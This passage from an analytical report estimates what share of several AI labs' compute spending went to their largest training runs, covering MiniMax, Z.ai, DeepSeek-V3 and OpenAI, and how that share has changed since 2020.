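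Z.ai's figures are less clearly contradictory. Subtracting $183 million from $216 million leaves $33 million for the second half of 2024, which is very little for a company that spent RMB 2.2 billion (about $305 million) on research and development that year. How Z.ai got its chips may partly explain the low figure. According to the *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* from Knowledge Atlas Technology (Z.ai's legal name at the time), the company mainly leased equipment in 2024 and recorded the leases as capital expenditure, then switched to buying computing as a service in 2025. Denain and Wu note that their figure for Z.ai includes only service fees paid to outside suppliers, so it would miss much of the leased computing.

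A rough correction can be made from compute's share of Z.ai's research and development expenses, which was about 83 percent in the first half of 2025. If the share was the same in the second half of 2024, and half of the 2024 expenses fell in those six months, Z.ai spent about $310 million on compute in the twelve months through June 2025. Final runs would be 9 percent of that, almost exactly OpenAI's share.

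Both corrections lower the shares, so they strengthen the main finding. They also show that the denominator can be off by about a third even when it comes from listing documents, the best evidence available for any of these labs.

Matching models to the wrong quarter changes the share very little for MiniMax, and less than it did for Anthropic, because MiniMax's spending was fairly flat. Its research and development expenses were $50 million in the fourth quarter of 2024, averaged $62 million over the next two quarters, and were $56 million in the third quarter of 2025.

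### MiniMax's video model

MiniMax's most expensive run was probably Hailuo 02, a video generation model. MiniMax disclosed too little to determine its training compute precisely. Denain and Wu estimate that the run cost $5 million to $51 million (90 percent interval), with a median of $18 million. They think this is reasonable because Hailuo brought in 32.7 percent of MiniMax's revenue in 2025, and labs tend to spend more on training the models that earn more. This check is fairly weak because a popular product can use a model that was cheap to train.

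Their numbers for Hailuo seem inconsistent at first. They describe its $18 million cost as about 40 percent of the cost of all MiniMax's final runs, but 22.6 percent of $141 million is $32 million, and $18 million is 56 percent of that.

The cause is probably that the estimate is skewed. The top of its interval is $33 million above the median, while the bottom is only $13 million below it. A few very expensive draws therefore raise the mean much more than the median. If the estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, its mean is about $23 million. The mean cost of all the final runs would then be about $42 million, and the $18 million median is 43 percent of that. So "about 40 percent" makes sense if it compares a median with a mean.

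Adding the medians of skewed quantities doesn't give the median of their total, and dividing one median by another doesn't give the median share. For example, multiplying 22.6 percent by $141 million and then by 40 percent gives $13 million for Hailuo 02, well below the published $18 million.

Skew doesn't explain everything, though. Without the Hailuo models, final runs account for 12.2 percent of development compute, or $17 million. Adding Hailuo 02's $18 million gives $35 million, more than the $32 million implied for all the runs together. Skew normally has the opposite effect, making the median of a total larger than the sum of the parts' medians. The remaining discrepancy of a few million dollars is small compared with the width of the interval.

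The 12.2 percent figure (12.3 percent in a footnote) is a lower bound on the final-run share for MiniMax's models other than Hailuo, its video model. Denain and Wu removed Hailuo's final runs from the numerator but left its experiments in the denominator, because MiniMax doesn't report them separately. If video's share of development compute matched its 32.7 percent share of revenue, final runs took about 18 percent (12.2 ÷ 0.673) of the development compute for the other models.

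To get from there to the largest-run share, the bill also has to include inference. Epoch AI puts MiniMax's inference compute at $38 million for the first nine months of 2025. The last quarter of 2024 probably added around $9 million, a third of that year's cost of sales. Together with development compute, the total for the twelve months to September 2025 is $188 million using Denain and Wu's figure, or about $229 million using the corrected one:

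- $18 million ÷ $188 million ≈ 9.6 percent
- $18 million ÷ $229 million ≈ 7.9 percent

The uncertainty in Hailuo 02's cost affects MiniMax's share far more than the choice of denominator does. With the larger compute bill, a cost of $5 million to $51 million gives a share of 2 to 22 percent. GPT-4.5's share of 5.7 percent falls within that range, so it is unclear whether MiniMax spent a larger share of its compute budget on its biggest run than OpenAI did.

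### Z.ai's GLM-4.5

Denain and Wu don't give a cost for any single Z.ai model, but GLM-4.5, the flagship from July 2025, can be priced from its published size. It has 355 billion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for any given token. This design, called a mixture of experts, cuts the cost of training because the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token applies only to the parameters in use. Z.ai trained the model on 23 trillion tokens:

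FLOP = 6 × 32 billion × 23 trillion ≈ 4.4 × 10^24

At 23 percent utilization, the middle of Denain and Wu's range, that takes 5.4 million H800-hours. At $2.12 an hour, it costs about $11 million. Across all combinations of their assumptions, the cost ranges from $5 million to $25 million. Reinforcement learning would add to this cost.

Z.ai had few cloud customers at the time, and it spent only $9 million on inference compute in the first half of 2025, so perhaps $15 million over the twelve months to June. On that estimate, GLM-4.5 accounted for 5 percent of total compute spending if development cost $216 million, and 3.5 percent if it cost $310 million. It also accounted for roughly two fifths of the cost of Z.ai's final training runs, compared with more than four fifths for GPT-4.5 at OpenAI in 2024.

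### Whether followers need fewer experiments

Denain and Wu use the three labs to test whether a company can catch up cheaply by learning from its rivals what works. If so, a lab behind the frontier should need fewer experiments and could spend a larger share of its development compute on final runs.

MiniMax fits the prediction, with a final-run share about twice OpenAI's. It may have saved on experiments by training on Claude's outputs. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models, more than Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek or to Moonshot, another Chinese lab.

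Z.ai doesn't fit, because its share is close to OpenAI's, and nearly identical after the correction to its bill. It may have learned from Claude too. Andon Labs, which tests AI models, found that the later GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude. Denain and Wu give this little weight because the web now contains a lot of text written by Claude, and a model could pick up the habit there.

MiniMax's high share is also weaker evidence because it depends on Hailuo 02, the least certain estimate in the study. Without the Hailuo models, the 90 percent interval is 6.4 to 23.5 percent, which includes the other two labs' shares. Denain and Wu don't draw a conclusion either way, because they have only three companies and the intervals are wide. Olmo 3's 18 percent share mildly supports the hypothesis, since its developers could read most of the work that came before it.

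Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* uses the same evidence to argue that copying doesn't help small labs much. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend far more on experiments than on final runs, so learning from others has evidently not made experiments unnecessary. Ideas also flow to large labs, which read academic papers and study open models, and researchers move between small and large labs in both directions.

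That argument is right about the share, but the share may be a poor measure of how much copying saves. Suppose a follower learns enough from the leader to skip half its experiments. It could spend the money saved on a larger final run, which would raise the share, or on other experiments, which would leave the share unchanged. It could also spend less overall. Z.ai's final runs cost about an eighteenth as much as OpenAI's, and its other development work cost about a twenty-fourth as much. Because these factors are similar, the ratio of final runs to other development was nearly the same at both labs, even though Z.ai spent some $4.8 billion less on development. The ratio doesn't measure how much of that saving came from copying and how much from building less capable models.

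Training on a rival's output could also raise the share just by changing what gets counted. A lab that generates its own synthetic data records the computing as development compute. If it gets the data from Claude instead, it pays for access or uses accounts that don't show up as a cloud bill for research, so its recorded compute spending falls even though it runs just as many experiments.

### The accounts since then

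Both companies have published results for the rest of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Neither reports development compute separately, so the share can't be calculated directly for those periods, but research and development expenses show which way it is moving.

| Research and development expenses | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $189.0 million | RMB 2,195 million |
| 2025 | $252.8 million | RMB 3,180 million |
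| First half of 2026 | $296.9 million | RMB 2,131 million |

MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) attributes the 2025 increase mainly to cloud computing for training. If compute stayed at 79 percent of these expenses, MiniMax spent about $199 million on development compute that year. Its cost of sales, which should include most of the computing for customers, was $59.0 million. Total compute spending would therefore be below $260 million, and Hailuo 02, at the median cost, would be at least 7 percent of it.

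MiniMax then spent more in six months than in all of 2025. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) again gives training as the main reason. All staff pay came to $68.9 million in the half-year, so even if every employee had worked in research, about $228 million would be left for compute and other costs. The 79 percent rule gives $234 million. Adding the $95.8 million cost of sales brings the total to roughly $325 million for the half-year, or $650 million annualized. A run would have to cost about $52 million to reach 8 percent of the annualized figure, nearly three times the median for Hailuo 02. MiniMax released a new language model, M3, during the half-year and a new video model, H3, shortly afterward, but there is no public cost estimate for either.

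The accounts may also become harder to use. MiniMax used to rent all its development computing. Its property and equipment rose from $1.6 million at the end of 2025 to $74.9 million in June 2026. If much of that is chips, part of the cost of training will start to appear as depreciation.

Z.ai's growth in 2025 came earlier than the annual figure suggests. Research and development expenses were about RMB 1.59 billion in each half, but total company-wide pay rose from RMB 500 million in the first half to RMB 864 million in the second, much of it in shares. Researchers must have received a good part of the increase, so spending on development compute probably fell in the second half. It was at most about $370 million for the full year.

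Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports a "compute multiplier", the revenue from the company's online services for every yuan it spends on computing, including training and inference. The multiplier rose about 14-fold from the first half of 2025. Revenue from those services rose about 28-fold, so spending on computing must have roughly doubled.

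The rest of the accounts support this. If non-compute R&D spending stayed at its 2025 level, spending on development compute was about RMB 1.85 billion ($276 million). Providing cloud services cost another RMB 622 million ($93 million), most of it presumably for inference. The total is 1.8 times the computing bill of a year earlier.

The mix of Z.ai's compute spending changed more than the total. Inference rose from about 5 percent of the company's compute in the first half of 2025 to about a quarter a year later, which alone lowers any training run's share. The annualized compute bill for 2026 is around $740 million, so a run would have to cost $26 million to $37 million to match GLM-4.5's share.

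Z.ai's detailed descriptions of its newer models don't suggest a run of that size. GLM-5.3-Flash, released in August 2026, uses 18 billion of its 320 billion parameters at a time, and its training data is on the scale of 30 trillion tokens. Pre-training cost about $8 million under the same assumptions as for GLM-4.5. But Z.ai designed the model to be cheap, and it is also training a larger base model.

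The larger GLM-5.3 has the same architecture and size as GLM-5.2 and differs only by a month of additional post-training. Denain and Wu's rule counts a shared base model once, so the cost of GLM-5.3 is that month's work alone. Z.ai released six versions of GLM in about 11 months. When a lab updates its models this often, its largest run may be a base model from the previous year, and most of its final runs in any twelve months may be post-training, the stage with the least certain utilization.

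### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 with a technical report that puts the whole training run at 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The dollar figure became famous a month later, when DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model built on V3, did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many tests. Many people took the figure as the cost of building a competitive AI lab.

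DeepSeek hadn't claimed that, and its report says the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. Lynskey, in *LLM History Series*, describes it as the marginal cost of the final run, excluding staff, earlier runs and years of infrastructure. It is the same kind of figure as the estimates for GPT-4.5 or Llama 3.1 405B, and it is unusually well documented.

DeepSeek's reported GPU-hours for V3 are believable. The model has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Pre-training used 2.664 million of the GPU-hours, so each chip did about 340 trillion operations a second. DeepSeek did much of the work in 8-bit precision. Utilization was about 23 percent of the 8-bit peak that Denain and Wu use for the H800, in the middle of their range for other Chinese models.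 DeepSeek would not have needed undisclosed chips for this run. Rental prices of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour would move the cost only to between $4 million and $8 million.

The main dispute is about the denominator, DeepSeek's annual compute spending. In January 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100 and H800, and that its servers had cost around $1.6 billion. Dario Amodei repeated the chip count in the essay where he gave the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but warned that he couldn't be certain of it. He put the price of the chips at about $1 billion and argued that DeepSeek's total spending was not vastly different from that of American labs.

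There are good reasons to be careful with the 50,000 figure. DeepSeek has not confirmed it. SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded it, which also used them for trading. About 30,000 were H20s, a model that Nvidia made slower to comply with American export rules. An H20 has about 15 percent of an H100's peak speed, so the whole collection was worth about 24,500 H100s for training. Some people nevertheless repeated the estimate as 50,000 H100s. Amodei also had an interest in the matter because he headed a competing lab and was arguing for tighter export controls.

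Dividing by the price of the servers would give V3 a share of 0.35 percent, with the same flaw as dividing a Llama run by Meta's capital expenditure. Chip-hours are better:

| Chips available for a year | Chip-hours | DeepSeek-V3's share |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 H800s, the cluster that trained V3 | 18 million | 15.5% |
| 24,500 H100-equivalents | 215 million | 1.3% |
| 50,000 chips, all counted as H100s | 438 million | 0.6% |

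The first row is an upper limit because it leaves out any chips DeepSeek owned outside the training cluster. The run used that cluster for only 57 days. The second row is the most reasonable reading of SemiAnalysis's estimate, but it is probably too low for 2024, when V3 was trained. DeepSeek would have had fewer chips for most of that year than in January 2025, and the hedge fund was using some of them. With half as many chips, the share would be 2.6 percent.

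Amodei's broader comparison depends on which American lab he had in mind. At $2 an hour, even 50,000 H100s would cost $876 million a year, which is roughly two fifths to half of Anthropic's 2024 compute bill but only about an eighth of OpenAI's. At the same rate, 24,500 H100-equivalents would cost $429 million a year, about what Anthropic spent in 2023.

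## Has the fraction changed since 2020, and why

OpenAI is the only lab with estimates for enough years to show a trend. Its largest training run fell from about 19 percent of its annual compute spending in 2022 to 6 percent in 2024 and 2 to 4 percent in 2026. The trend at other labs is unclear, partly because published growth rates for training costs disagree.

The fraction probably fell at OpenAI for different reasons at different times. Between 2022 and 2024, spending on development grew much faster than the cost of the largest run. Since 2024, growth in inference spending could explain most or all of the further decline.

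### The cases side by side

The table gives central estimates, with ranges in parentheses where the uncertainty is large. All costs except Gemini Ultra's are at rental prices. Where the denominator is chip time, the share is a fraction of computing capacity, not dollars.

| Lab and year | Largest run | Cost | Denominator | Share of total compute | Share of development compute | Share of capital expenditure | Confidence |
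|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2020 | GPT-3 | $4.6 million | $31 million to $210 million, interpolated | 5% (2–15%) | — | — | Very low |
| OpenAI, 2022 | GPT-4 | $78 million ($40 million to over $100 million) | $416 million, reported spending | 19% (10–24%) | About 21% | — | Medium |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Nothing known above GPT-4 | Up to $78 million | $1 billion to $2 billion, estimated | At most 4–8% | — | — | Low |
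| OpenAI, 2024 | GPT-4.5 | $390 million ($205 million to $750 million) | $6.8 billion, investor documents | 6% (3–11%) | 8% (4–15%) | — | Medium |
| OpenAI, 2025 | GPT-5 | Probably up to $390 million | $16 billion, reported spending | At most 2.4% | At most 4–5% | — | Low |
| OpenAI, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | $1.1 billion to $2.2 billion | $50 billion, planned spending | 2–4% | 4–9% | — | Low |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $20 million to $50 million | $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, estimated | 1–3% | — | — | Low |
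| Google, 2023 | Gemini Ultra | $30 million ($13 million to $70 million), amortized | $4.6 billion, a guess from an expense line | — | 0.7% (0.3–1.5%) | — | Very low |
| Meta, 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | $62 million to $93 million | The AI lab's chip time | 2.3% (1.2–4.7%) | About 3% | 0.2% | Medium |
| xAI, 2025 | Grok 4 | $490 million | The AI lab's chip time | 8–10% | 8–11% | 3.9% | Medium |
| MiniMax, year to September 2025 | Hailuo 02 | $18 million ($5 million to $51 million) | $188 million to $229 million, mostly from filings | 8–10% (2–27%) | 10–13% | — | Low |
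| Z.ai, year to June 2025 | GLM-4.5 | $11 million ($5 million to $25 million) | $231 million to $325 million, mostly from filings | 3.5–5% (1.5–11%) | 3.5–5% | — | Low |
| DeepSeek, 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | $5.6 million | Chip time, disputed | 0.6–15% | — | 0.35% of the servers' price | Very low |

The fraction varies about as much between labs as it does from year to year at OpenAI. In 2025, Grok 4 took roughly four times as large a share of xAI's compute spending as GPT-5 took of OpenAI's. Comparing GPT-4 in 2022 with Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 would therefore show a steep decline even if the fraction had not changed at either lab.

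Capital expenditure is useless for spotting a trend, and counting only AI hardware doesn't help much. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) cites estimates that Meta spent $20 billion on AI servers in 2024, about half of its capital expenditure. Training Llama 3.1 405B cost 0.3 to 0.5 percent of that $20 billion, far below the 2.3 percent of the lab's chip time that it used.

The OpenAI estimates suggest that the share rose from about 5 percent in 2020 to 19 percent in 2022 before falling, but the 2020 figure is too weak to establish the rise. A series that began in 2019 might also start higher, because Epoch AI lists training costs of $4 million for OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 system, in December 2019 and only $2 million for GPT-3 five months later.

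OpenAI's big runs also come about two years apart, so comparing single years can exaggerate a change. GPT-4 cost 3 to 6 percent of OpenAI's combined compute spending for 2022 and 2023, while GPT-4.5 cost 1.7 percent of the combined spending for 2024 and 2025. The fraction still fell, but possibly by only a factor of two, compared with more than three between 2022 and 2024 alone.

### What the growth rates imply

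The growth rates of costs and spending give another way to test for a trend:

yearly factor for the share = yearly growth of run cost ÷ yearly growth of spending

A factor below 1 means the share is falling. If each year the largest run costs 2.4 times as much and the lab's compute spending triples, the factor is 2.4 divided by 3, or 0.8, and a share of 10 percent falls to 6.4 percent in two years.

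The 2.4 figure comes from Cottier and colleagues, who fitted a trend to 41 models published between late 2015 and the end of 2023. Each was among the ten models with the most training compute when it came out. The 90 percent confidence interval is 2.0 to 2.9. Using rental prices gives 2.5, and leaving out models trained on Google's TPUs, whose costs are less certain, gives about 3.0.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a much higher growth rate for training costs, 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's list of training costs still uses the older rate of 2.4-fold. *Trends in AI* doesn't state what period the newer rate covers, but the rate is consistent with two others on the same dashboard. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Dividing 5 by 1.49 gives cost growth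 of about 3.4-fold a year.

For spending, You gives growth of about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic.

| Yearly growth of run costs | Factor at OpenAI | Factor at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4-fold | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.17 | 0.88 |

At Anthropic the share falls with either rate. At OpenAI it falls with the older rate and rises with the newer one.

This is only a rough check because the two kinds of rate describe different things. Cottier and colleagues measured an industry trend that ended in 2023, while Anthropic's spending trend starts in 2023. Their sample also covers many developers, so the industry's costs rise when a richer company starts training large models, even if no existing lab spends a larger share on its biggest run. They used amortized costs in constant dollars, whereas the labs mostly pay rent at current prices.

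Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that GPU-hour prices had risen about 30 percent that year. Anthropic's compute bill rose from 48 to 58 percent of revenue between the second and third quarters, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), partly because of expensive short-term contracts. These contracts have little effect on the long-term trend, since removing the $1.7 billion they may have added lowers Anthropic's growth in compute spending since 2023 only from about 4.2-fold a year to 4.0-fold.

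The end date also affects the measured growth in run costs. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to July 2026 and finds that the cost of the most expensive known run has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4. That is about twofold a year. But the most expensive known run was still Grok 4, from July 2025. Measured only up to that release, the cost rose from $40 million to $500 million in 2.3 years, or threefold a year. Nearly the same data therefore imply a factor of either 0.7 or 1.0 for OpenAI.

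OpenAI's own runs and bills avoid most of these mismatches, though they give only two intervals:

| Period | Yearly growth of spending | Yearly growth of largest run | Yearly factor for the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2024 | 4.0-fold | 2.2-fold | 0.55 |
| 2024 to 2026 | 2.7-fold | 1.7- to 2.4-fold | 0.62–0.88 |

The share fell in both periods, and probably more slowly in the second. These factors come from the same estimates as the comparison table, so they aren't independent evidence. They do show that OpenAI's largest runs have grown more slowly than the industry's 3.5-fold rate.

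Comparing FLOP with computing capacity gives a similar result. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI's capacity has grown about fourfold a year, roughly as fast as the compute used in frontier runs, which has grown four- to fivefold. That would make the share stable. But Epoch AI also warns that data on closed models are limited after early 2025. OpenAI's runs also grew more slowly than the industry trend. GPT-4.5 came two years after GPT-4 and used about ten times as much compute, which is growth of 3.1-fold a year. Astra's pre-training used about four times as much as GPT-4.5, or twofold growth a year. Even if reinforcement learning doubled Astra's total, the growth would be 2.8-fold a year.

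### A fall against the total or against development

A larger inference bill lowers the largest run's share of total spending, but it can't lower the run's share of development compute. The two effects multiply:

largest-run share = (largest run ÷ development compute) × (development compute ÷ total compute)

ChatGPT had barely launched in 2022, so development was perhaps 90 percent of OpenAI's compute spending that year, compared with 74 percent in 2024. That change alone would have lowered the largest run's share of total compute spending by a factor of 1.2, but the share fell by a factor of 3.3. The remaining factor of 2.7 came from a drop in the largest run's share of development compute, from about 21 percent to 8 percent.

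The dispute over OpenAI's 2024 inference bill doesn't affect the fall in the largest run's share of development compute. If inference cost $3.8 billion instead of $1.8 billion, the run's share of total compute spending fell further, but GPT-4.5 still took 8 percent of the $5 billion spent on development. Errors in the run costs matter more. The fall would disappear only if Microsoft's discount brought GPT-4's cost down to $52 million, or 14 percent of development compute, and GPT-4.5's cost was at the top of its range, or 15 percent.

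Epoch AI found that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between development and inference in 2025. If the split was the same in 2026, the shift toward inference since 2024 would by itself have lowered GPT-4.5's share of total compute from 5.7 to 3.9 percent, which is within Astra's range of 2.2 to 4.4 percent. Astra would have taken 4 to 9 percent of development compute, compared with GPT-4.5's 8 percent, so OpenAI may be putting as large a share of its development compute into its largest run as it did in 2024. In 2025, the largest run's share of both total and development compute dipped, unless OpenAI had a larger run that isn't publicly known.

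### Explanations for the decline

**Inference for customers.** Serving customers explains much of the change at OpenAI after 2024. At Anthropic, however, inference seems to have taken a smaller share of compute in 2026 than in 2025, despite much higher revenue. As serving improves, demand can grow much faster than the number of chips before inference needs a larger share of them. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity for inference for AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

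**More experiments** would lower both shares, so they are the most natural explanation for the fall between 2022 and 2024. According to Transformer, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas says a lab wants to be sure it has the right algorithm before committing compute to a large run. Preparation took more than four fifths of the compute for Olmo 3, so heavy experimentation is possible. But the evidence for OpenAI is indirect, because some of its 2024 development spending outside the known final runs may have paid for failed or unfinished large runs.

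xAI offers a partial test. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that xAI had tried to "brute force" its way to a result with Grok 4 instead of improving its algorithms. If it had skipped experiments on a large scale, the run should have taken an unusually large share of development compute. Yet Grok 4 took 8 to 11 percent of xAI's development chip time in 2025, which is not clearly more than GPT-4.5 took at OpenAI in 2024: 8 percent of development spending, or about 13 percent of development chip time. xAI was expanding so fast that new chips may have hidden the difference, so this is weak evidence against Lohn's view.

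Reinforcement learning and synthetic data affect the largest run's share of compute spending in opposite directions. Reinforcement learning counts toward the final run, which raises the share, but the experiments behind it add only to total spending and so lower it, as they probably did for GPT-5.

The numerator excludes compute used to generate synthetic data, even when that data replaces work that would once have been part of the training run. Dean guesses that OpenAI spent 20 percent of its 2024 compute generating synthetic data, equivalent to 50,000 H100s running all year, or 438 million GPU-hours. That is more than twice the central estimate for GPT-4.5. Even if the true figure is half that, whether to count this work as part of a training run affects the fraction more than most of the uncertainty about prices does. There is no comparable estimate for 2022, so no one can yet measure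 how much of the decline is due to the growth of synthetic data.

A lab that trains more models can spend a smaller fraction of its compute budget on the largest one, even if the fraction it spends on all final runs stays the same. This can't have mattered much at OpenAI in 2024, when GPT-4.5 accounted for more than four fifths of the cost of all final runs. It could matter more now. In August 2026, Astra-class models were using only about a quarter of the chips in the reinforcement learning workloads that OpenAI analyzed. At Z.ai, GLM-4.5 accounted for about two fifths of final-run costs, so its share of compute spending would have been more than twice as high if Z.ai had spent all of its final-run budget on that model.

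A run's share of computing capacity is the fraction of the lab's chips it uses multiplied by the fraction of the year it lasts. Very long runs are wasteful because a lab that starts later can use better chips and algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile and that frontier runs will reach that length around 2027, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2025 to 2029. In its sample of 38 large language models, training time has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020.

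This limit probably hasn't lowered the share so far. GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train, according to a leak that Transformer cites, and GPT-4.5 took about 122, both well below nine months. The limit could matter later, since longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If run length stopped growing and everything else continued, annual growth in run costs would drop from 3.5-fold to 2.5-fold, and the yearly factor at OpenAI would fall from 1.17 to 0.83.

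**Limits on cluster size.** GPT-4.5 used about 29 percent of OpenAI's average fleet in 2024, while Astra's pre-training used less than 7 percent of the expected average for 2026. Both estimates assume a 122-day run, so the drop in the fraction of annual compute comes entirely from using a smaller part of the fleet.

One reason may be that a lab's chips are spread across too many sites. You estimated that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have tied up about half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months in 2025, which he told Transformer would be "pretty irresponsible". Only xAI's Colossus site seemed large enough to hold such a run, and training across distant sites is less efficient. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a similar spread at Anthropic, with 1.43 gigawatts of data centers under development for the company at five sites, the largest only 430 megawatts. Forlini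 reports that Anthropic spent years building software that assigns work to different kinds of chips across its cloud suppliers. This software makes a mixed fleet more useful but doesn't combine the chips into a single cluster.

Still, cluster size was not an absolute barrier. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters, and in 2025 it had enough chips for a billion-dollar run. Capacity at the largest site is also growing quickly. Lee expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be able to do over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027, up from a little over 20 at the largest site in December 2025. That would be about 3.4-fold growth a year, not far below the growth of OpenAI's fleet. Cluster size therefore explains a pause in 2025 better than a decline over four years.

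### The case for a steady or rising share

Dean's April 2025 forecast puts training runs at 40 percent of OpenAI's compute in 2024, 2025 and 2026. This seems to contradict Epoch AI's breakdown, in which all final runs took about 7 percent of 2024 compute spending. Much of the difference probably comes from definitions, because Dean's category isn't limited to released models. In its investor documents, OpenAI also labeled $3 billion as training, or 44 percent of the estimated $6.8 billion total.

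The two estimates are much closer for the largest run. Dean describes one pre-training run that used 100,000 H100s for four months, in a year when OpenAI used an average of 250,000. That is 13 percent of the year's chip time, compared with almost 10 percent for GPT-4.5 in the estimate based on OpenAI's data center power. Dean also describes reinforcement learning on 100,000 H100s for two and a half months, which brings the total to only 22 percent and leaves about half of his 40 percent for training unaccounted for. He calls this part of the forecast exploratory. He expects training's share to fall to 20 percent by the end of 2027, as research experiments grow from 4 to 35 percent of compute.

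Leaving out post-training can make the fraction appear to fall when it hasn't, because post-training was a tiny part of GPT-4's run but about half of Grok 4's. The low end of Astra's range, 2.2 percent, covers only pre-training, so a fair comparison with earlier models should give more weight to the upper part of the range.

Secret runs are a more serious gap. Epoch AI's list of key findings still has Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but other labs may have trained larger models and published too little for an estimate. A commenter in the forum thread *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* guesses that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, were the right size for runs with 10 to 25 times GPT-4's compute. At 30 percent utilization and $2 per GPU-hour, that much compute costs $390 million to $980 million, or 6 to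 14 percent of Anthropic's 2025 compute bill. If Opus 4.5 used that much, the largest run's share of Anthropic's compute spending has risen since Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

That guess is about the models' size, and nobody outside the labs knows how long they trained. There is also some evidence in the other direction. Epoch AI noted in September 2025 that most leading models since GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. The largest runs did not always produce the best models, so labs had less reason to make their biggest runs as large as possible.

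Even if the estimate for OpenAI misses a run, the fraction has probably still fallen since 2022. The missing run would have had to cost almost $1.3 billion to make up 19 percent of 2024 compute spending. At the price assumed for GPT-4.5, that is about 600 million GPU-hours, or nearly a third of OpenAI's estimated capacity for the year. A run using half of the GPUs for three months, which You thought irresponsible, would have taken about an eighth of a year's capacity.

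The fraction could rise in the future. Epoch AI argues that data centers kept growing while training runs grew more slowly, which leaves labs room to scale up training suddenly. On its dashboard, Epoch now estimates that Colossus 2 has 1.5 million H100-equivalents and expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. A lab with a site the size of Colossus 2 and as many chips in total as OpenAI's expected average for 2026 could put 13 percent of its annual chip time into a single four-month run, a larger share than GPT-4.5 took.

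Slower growth in total compute would also raise the largest run's share. OpenAI expects its data center capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI calculates that if this means 12 gigawatts, capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year from the end of 2025, down from threefold a year in the previous two years. If compute spending also grew 2.5-fold a year and the cost of the largest run grew 3.5-fold, the run's share would rise by 40 percent a year.
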